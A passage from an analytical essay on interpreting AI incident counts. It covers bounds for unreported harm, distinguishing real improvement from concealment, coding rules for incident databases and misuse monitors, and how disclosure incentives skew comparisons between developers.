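Total harm may have gone either way, but broad harm fell and precise harm rose, although the rise starts from only four recorded cases.

### Bounds in recent work on AI risk

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using Manski's bounds with AI incident databases to study whether more highly automated systems cause more harm. The bounds would give an interval around the observed difference that widens with the share of unreported incidents. The proposal is only a few sentences long, and the paper does not apply it to any data.

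*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds from real cases, using 487 records of events involving AI agents. The researchers classified the agent itself as having acted in 380 of these, and 33 per cent of the 380 as involving real harm. They considered the agent's role debatable in 113 records. Reclassifying those records to make the percentage as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27 to 42 per cent. This range accounts for doubtful classifications but not for undisclosed events, and the researchers decline to treat their yearly counts as a trend in risk. They disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

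Mengesha and colleagues use probabilities instead of fixed limits. An uncertainty factor of 2, for example, means the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. Analysts choose the factor by judgement and centre the range on their own estimate, so the method can give a high probability to a wrong conclusion if they overlook a shift to precise harm. If an analyst assumed 25 per cent detection in both years of the invented example and an uncertainty factor of 1.5, the method would give a probability of about 99 per cent that harm had fallen.

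### What improvement and concealment each predict

To find out why a count fell, publishers need evidence that does not come from the reports being counted. The table shows what they could expect to find under each explanation.

| Evidence | If harm fell | If harm continued but became harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in repeated surveys who say they were victims | Falls | Stays level or rises |
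| Delay between a harm and its discovery | Changes little | Grows |
| Average loss per recorded case | Changes little | Often rises, as abusers pick more profitable victims |
| Share of cases that come to light through forensic checks or leaks | Changes little | Rises |
| Mix of broad and precise harm in an independent sample | Fewer broad cases and no more precise ones | Fewer broad cases and more precise ones |

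Surveys usually provide the clearest evidence, except where victims do not know what happened to them. In those cases, a falling survey figure could mean either that there is less harm or that victims notice less of it.

The delay before discovery is easy to misread. Cases from last year that will take five years to discover are not in the record yet, so growing concealment can at first look like faster discovery. If cases are grouped by the year of discovery, a real fall in harm can look like slower discovery, because a larger share of newly discovered cases will be old and the average delay will grow. A fairer comparison gives each year's cases the same time to be discovered, for instance by counting cases from 2024 at the end of 2026 and cases from 2025 at the end of 2027.

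Recent counts also need caution because incident reports can arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, but a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A count of self-driving incidents taken in January will therefore make the previous year look safer than it was.

The average loss per case is ambiguous too. It rises if fraudsters choose richer victims, but also if people with small losses stop reporting them or banks get better at blocking small frauds. Some fraudsters may also take less from each victim to avoid attention, which would lower the average even as their fraud became harder to detect.

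Hidden cases can change as a share of all reported cases even when their number does not. Suppose ordinary reports of spyware fall from 95 to 45 a year while forensic laboratories find five cases each year. The forensic share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. Infections per 1,000 phones checked in a similar group of people would be more informative. Leaks are less suitable for tracking a trend because a single leak can reveal a decade of abuse.

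### Rules for databases and misuse monitors

Editors can make these comparisons possible by recording how each case came to light and how selectively the abuser chose the victims. Jiao and colleagues did not code the reporting channel for their 1,331 incidents involving children, so their data cannot show whether a type of harm grew or one channel became more active. Kumar and colleagues did code it:

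| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a weakness to its vendor or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

With twice as many disclosed weaknesses, the registry would be 41 per cent larger but contain almost no more harm.

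Three levels would be enough to code how selective an abuse was: anyone the abuser could reach, a chosen group such as one bank's customers, or identified individuals. Editors also need an "unknown" category because news reports often omit this detail. If they find 60 broad cases, 20 precise cases and 40 unknown ones, they can report that between 17 and 50 per cent of all cases are precise. Two people should code each case without seeing each other's answers. In the agent registry, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so the researchers could not measure how often the two would have agreed independently.

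Trout and colleagues suggest recording each incident's start and end dates, its estimated losses and any forensic evidence. If editors also record the date of the first report, analysts can calculate the reporting delay and the loss per case.

Database editors and AI companies should also publish how much they searched, such as the number of articles the editors screened or accounts the company's staff reviewed. Dividing cases by effort does not fully correct for changes in effort, because investigators usually start with the most suspicious accounts and find fewer cases with each extra hour. A company can keep part of its search constant by reviewing the same number of randomly chosen accounts each quarter, using the same criteria.

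When a company introduces a new detection tool, it can run the old one alongside it for a while. If the old tool finds 200 abusive accounts in a quarter and the new one finds 300, analysts can divide later counts by about 1.5 before comparing them with earlier ones. The company's testers can also send abusive requests and count how many the tool catches, which measures detection directly, but only for methods the testers know about.

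Publishers should report broad and precise harms separately and give a best estimate with its bounds. They should not report a trend when the bounds allow both a rise and a fall. They should still publish the counts, with a statement such as "Recorded incidents fell by half, but we cannot tell whether harm fell."

### Can concealment explain away any improvement?

The most serious objection to this approach is that it could prevent anyone from ever concluding that harm had fallen. Whenever a count fell, someone could say that the harm had merely become hidden, and that claim would be worthless if no evidence could count against it.

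The break-even test makes the claim that a falling count hides rising harm specific enough to check. If the count falls from 304 to 150, harm can have increased only if detection fell by more than half. If the count falls to 15, detection must have fallen by more than 95 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues' crash rate for self-driving cars fell by just over 40 per cent in a year. If the mileage estimates are right, the improvement could be false only if companies failed to report at least that share of the crashes they would have reported a year earlier, despite their legal duty to do so. Investigators could look for such a large gap in police and insurance records.

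Publishers can also announce in advance which results they would count as an improvement. Before collecting figures, the publisher of a database of voice-clone fraud might commit to reporting a decline only if the share of people who say in a survey that they were victims fell by at least a quarter, banks' figures for impersonation losses fell, and forensic checks on a random sample of fraud complaints found no more cloned voices than before. The publisher would also define what counts as a deterioration and commit to reporting no trend if the evidence conflicted. This would make it harder for a company seeking credit or a campaigner expecting the worst to pick only the evidence that suited them.

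People who suspect concealment need evidence too. In the first set of bounds, the claim that harm almost tripled has no more support than the claim that it fell by 61 per cent. Some harms may leave no usable evidence, such as surveillance that victims never discover, if the perpetrators destroy the records. Publishers and their critics then both have to admit that they do not know the trend.

### The cost of getting it wrong

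Governments may have to act before anyone knows whether harm rose or fell. Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret for such decisions. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose recorded fraud has fallen and a regulator is considering whether to drop a safeguard. The figures below are invented, and we assume the survey gives a definite answer.

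| Decision | Regret if fraud fell | Regret if fraud rose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the safeguard | 0 | €10 million |
| Keep the safeguard | €2 million | 0 |
| Pay for a survey, then decide | €1 million | €1 million |

The regulator should pay for the survey, or keep the safeguard if no survey is possible. If no survey were possible and keeping the safeguard would waste €12 million should it prove unnecessary, dropping it would be better. This method doesn't require the regulator to know the probability that fraud fell, but it lets a very unlikely outcome determine the decision if that outcome would be costly enough.

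False alarms can spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog which stated that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported on the post under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The claim may have been true, but readers could easily have thought that researchers had measured it. A false alarm can divert money from worse problems or lead officials to search private messages unnecessarily, while false reassurance can leave victims unprotected.

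Counts can also lead people to blame the wrong developer. Suppose one developer has 1,000 harmful cases and publishes 400 of them, while another has 2,000 and publishes 100. The second looks four times as safe but causes twice as much harm. By the break-even test, the second is safer only if its disclosure rate is more than a quarter of the first's. Its rate is 5% and the first's is 40%, so the ratio is only an eighth.

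Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry. Allmendinger and colleagues found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the American financial regulator, except Alphabet. The databases' bias towards large, English-speaking companies may explain part of this. A customer who avoided OpenAI because of its count might choose a company that journalists rarely examine.

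Fining companies for cases they disclose would give them another reason to stop looking for cases. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. Regulators could reduce this incentive by imposing smaller fines for cases a company finds and reports itself than for cases outsiders uncover. The company should still have to compensate the victims, so that it can't use disclosure to avoid responsibility.
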